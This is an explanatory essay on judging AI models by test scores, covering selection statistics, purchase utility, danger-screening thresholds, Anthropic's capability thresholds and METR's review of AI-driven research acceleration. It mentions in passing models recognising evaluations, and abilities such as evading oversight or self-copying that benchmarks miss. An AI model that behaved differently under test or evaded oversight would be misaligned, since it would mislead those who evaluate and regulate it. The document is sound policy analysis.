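In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell calculated how much a test raises the share of good hires. Their answer depends on the validity coefficient, the *selection ratio* (the share of candidates that the employer accepts) and the base rate, here the share of candidates who would do well if the employer picked at random. Let $X$ be the test score and $Y$ the quality of the work, with $x_0$ and $y_0$ as the lowest acceptable values. If $s$ is the selection ratio, the share of accepted candidates who do well is

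$$P(Y > y_0 \mid X > x_0) = \frac{P(X > x_0,\ Y > y_0)}{s}$$

The table applies this to AI models, assuming a joint bell curve and a correlation of 0.50 in every cell.

| Share of models that are good enough | Buyer takes the top tenth | Buyer takes the top half | Buyer rejects only the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 84% | 67% | 54% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 92% |

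A buyer who takes only the top scorers gains most when about half the models are good enough, as the chance of a good purchase then rises from 50 to 84 per cent. If nine models in ten are good enough, the score can add little. If only one in ten is, the score triples the chance of a good purchase, but two purchases in three still fail. A company that wants to exclude only the worst models gains little from the score in any row of the table.

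The correlation has to apply to the models under consideration. Among a few leading models it may be closer to 0.20, which would lower the 84 per cent to 64 per cent.

### A purchasing example

Taylor and Russell's method treats a barely adequate model and an excellent one as equally good. Later psychologists, mainly Hubert Brogden, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, put a money value on the difference. For a single purchase, the expected gain over choosing at random is

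$$\Delta U = r \cdot SD_y \cdot \bar{z} - C$$

where $SD_y$ is the standard deviation, in money, of what the candidates' work is worth to the buyer, $\bar{z}$ is the chosen candidate's expected test score in standard units, and $C$ is the cost of testing.

Take a firm that has to choose one of five models for a year. The best of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The firm can rely on a free public benchmark that correlates at 0.30 with the value of the work, or run its own trial, which correlates at 0.70 and costs $50,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

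| | Gain from the benchmark | Gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm, $SD_y$ = $200,000 | $70,000 | $113,000 |
| Small firm, $SD_y$ = $20,000 | $7,000 | −$34,000 |

The trial is the better choice when $SD_y$ exceeds about $107,000. The large firm should therefore run it and the small firm should not, even though each correlation is the same for both firms.

The formula also gives the most a buyer should pay for a higher score. If two models are half a standard deviation apart on the benchmark, the large firm can expect the better scorer to be worth $30,000 more a year (0.30 × 0.5 × $200,000), so it shouldn't pay more than that extra each year.

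The formula's weak point is $SD_y$, which most firms would have to guess. The formula also assumes that each unit of quality is worth the same everywhere on the scale. This assumption fails for a model that usually writes slightly better memos but occasionally deletes a client's records.

### Screening for dangerous models

Rare outcomes are harder to screen for. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will flag 4 dangerous models and about 10 others.

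| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous models | 4 | 1 |
| 95 safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 |

The test flags 13 or 14 models, of which 4 are dangerous, and misses one. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

If half of all models were dangerous, the same test would be right about 89 per cent of the models it flagged.

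A 30 per cent chance of danger is a good reason to examine a model more closely. Whether it justifies restricting the model depends on the costs. If missing a dangerous model costs $k$ times as much as restricting a safe one, a regulator minimises the expected cost by restricting any model whose chance of being dangerous exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a safe one, the cut-off is a 50 per cent chance of danger, so the regulator should ignore the flag. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is just under 5 per cent, and the regulator should restrict the flagged models and release the unflagged ones, whose chance of being dangerous is about 1.2 per cent. If a miss is 100 times as bad, even the unflagged models are too risky to release on this evidence.

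The regulator can also change the score at which the test flags a model. The next table is based on the assumption that dangerous and safe models have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread. Restricting one safe model counts as a loss of 1.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models restricted | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
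| Release everything | 0 | 0 | **5** | 100 | 500 |
| High threshold | 2.5 | 1.6 | **4.1** | 52 | 252 |
| Original threshold | 4 | 9.5 | 10.5 | **29.5** | 110 |
| Low threshold | 4.75 | 30 | 30 | 35 | **55** |
| Restrict everything | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a safe one, using the original threshold is worse than having no test. If it is 100 times as bad, the best of these rules restricts 30 safe models to catch nearly all the dangerous ones. People who disagree about where to set a threshold may therefore agree about the test but disagree about how bad each error is.

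Nobody knows the catch rate or the base rate for AI models. No developer has a collection of models known to be dangerous, because evidence on misuse in biology and cybersecurity rarely identifies the model involved. Even if a developer had five such models and the test caught four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 28 to 99 per cent.

### Thresholds in a developer's safety policy

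AI companies have *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they plan stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in words. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The policy sets no passing score for this, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Scores serve as evidence in a broader argument, which the company publishes in its risk reports.

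This flexibility helps because a fixed pass mark could be too strict or too lenient if a test is saturated or a model recognises it. But it also lets a company decide what counts as evidence after seeing the results. The consequences have become more flexible too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

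The threshold for automated research is the most numerical, and a company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much to research and with the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

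Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better methods) by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, very roughly estimates that AI would have to make them ten times as productive. A survey in which staff report working twice as fast would therefore suggest that the company was well short of the threshold. Such surveys are also weak evidence. METR (2026) concluded in May that the one in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

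### Anthropic's November statement

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

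On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with the report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

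Acting on expectations makes sense when some errors do more harm than others. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced the models, so a company that waits for a clear doubling will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and detailed logs of critical development work. AI systems would search these logs for threats from people and models.

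### METR's independent assessment

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

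The main public evidence is the slope over time of Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The result also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

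A slope twice as steep also may not mean twice the progress, because equal steps on the index aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. All of this concerns only tasks that a program or a model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR accepts no payment for such work, which makes its conclusion easier to trust, but Anthropic granted the access and controlled what METR could publish.

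METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the redacted material, concludes from the October figures that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

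These disagreements are partly about what to do with an uncertain number. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be above or below 2. If that is a 95 per cent interval, and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about half. A company that considered a late warning 20 times as bad as an early one should have acted once that chance reached 5 per cent. With the same relative uncertainty, it would have reached 5 per cent at a central estimate of about 1.4. For such a company, it hardly matters whether the August figure was 1.97 or slightly over 2.

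### What governments can require

Governments can now demand some of this evidence themselves. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. Lawfare reported in October that a June executive order in the United States called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But the export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market that month was compulsory. The administration has declined to release information on its framework, so outsiders can't tell how much test scores count in it.

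A regulator that relied on public benchmarks would also have large gaps in its evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Developers have private tests for some of these abilities, which is a good reason to give regulators access.

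Caban also proposes that when scores decide deployment or compliance, graders should reach an agreement of at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. Meeting this standard would require paying for extra graders, and graders who share a bias could still meet it. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation in Caban's survey, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Caban's other proposal is less convincing. It multiplies the validity of a benchmark's tasks, its simulated users and its graders to get an upper limit on total validity, so losses of 30, 20 and 25 per cent leave at most 42 per cent. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it isn't a true limit. Correlations don't generally multiply this way, because errors at different stages can be related and may partly cancel.

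### Ranking by out-of-sample prediction

Patel and colleagues argue in their June position paper that leaderboards should favour agents whose rank stays stable on unfamiliar tasks. They propose three tests, in order of difficulty. The first holds back a random part of the benchmark. The second ranks agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as pumps. The third rewrites the tasks without changing what they require, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

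Pass rates can change greatly with the type of equipment or the wording of requests. On a related benchmark that they cite, pass rates were 84.1 per cent for bearings and 42.7 per cent for motors. Pass rates fell from 80.6 to 48.6 per cent when requests imitated the vague wording of real operators.

A correlation between two rankings describes the whole leaderboard, so it can't rank individual agents. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest a score for each agent $c$:

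$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average on the ordinary tasks, $\sigma_c$ measures how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of its task scores. They haven't fixed the weights or the form of the equation. The last term would need to change for pass-or-fail tasks, because an agent that passes 74 per cent of them has a gap of 1, the largest possible, while one that passes 24 per cent has a gap of 0 and receives no penalty for it.

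They also commit to conditions that they would accept as refuting their position. One is a correlation of 0.85 or more between the rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, on at least two of the three tests. This commitment is admirable, but the condition is hard to check with few agents. By the usual approximation, it takes about 50 agents for an observed correlation of 0.75 to rule out a true correlation of 0.85. Having few tasks can also make the rankings unstable.

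Patel and colleagues describe four kinds of rewritten task. Adding one of each kind to the original would mean five runs per task instead of one, and they worry that only wealthy institutions could afford this. All their tests also stay within one benchmark for industrial maintenance, so the results can't show whether operators would find an agent useful.

### Matching tasks to abilities

Another approach predicts whether an AI system will succeed at each individual task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes one version. A model rates each test question on 18 scales, which cover demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. An AI system's results on those questions then show what level of each demand it can handle.

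The profile can distinguish between models with the same average score. Suppose model A can handle level 5 in specialist knowledge and level 3 in planning, while B can handle 3 and 5. A task that needs level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in planning suits A, but B will probably fail it.

The small number of models is less of a problem for this approach, because each model answers thousands of questions. Most of the work is rating the buyer's own tasks, which takes little effort if a model does it. But the ratings may miss what makes office work hard, such as knowing which colleague to ask. Profiles also help only if models differ in their relative strengths as well as in overall ability. Desai and colleagues found that treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities barely improved predictions, so the gain over a general index may be small for many tasks.

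### Trials on an organisation's own tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *local validation*, in which an organisation tries models on a sample of its own work, as Epoch AI did. The organisation should draw the tasks at random from recent work, because people who pick them by hand tend to choose interesting or tidy ones. The models should have the tools and instructions they would have in use, and the graders shouldn't know which model produced which output.

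Such a trial needs more tasks than one might think. If two models get different verdicts on a share $d$ of the tasks, and their true success rates differ by $\delta$, the number of tasks needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

With $d$ = 0.3, detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 59 tasks, and detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 235. If an expert needs an hour to grade each pair of results, the 235-task trial takes 235 hours to grade. A smaller trial can still show whether a model is close to good enough. With 60 tasks, a success rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points.

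A trial of a few models can't establish how well a public benchmark predicts local results. An employer testing job applicants has the same problem with a small study, but can combine its results with the average from hundreds of others. Nobody has compiled such an average for AI benchmarks. A buyer can still choose a model without one, because the trial measures the work itself. If firms published their trial results alongside the models' benchmark scores, someone could eventually compile the average.

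Trial results also go out of date quickly. After a two-month trial, a firm may find that the provider has replaced the winning model or changed the model's instructions. The firm can rerun the same tasks on each new version as long as they stay private, but it has to pay for grading each time.

Local validation is least useful for the most serious risks. A bank can count a model's errors on 200 loan files before letting it work without supervision, but a regulator can't release a model in one city to test whether anyone will use it to build a weapon.
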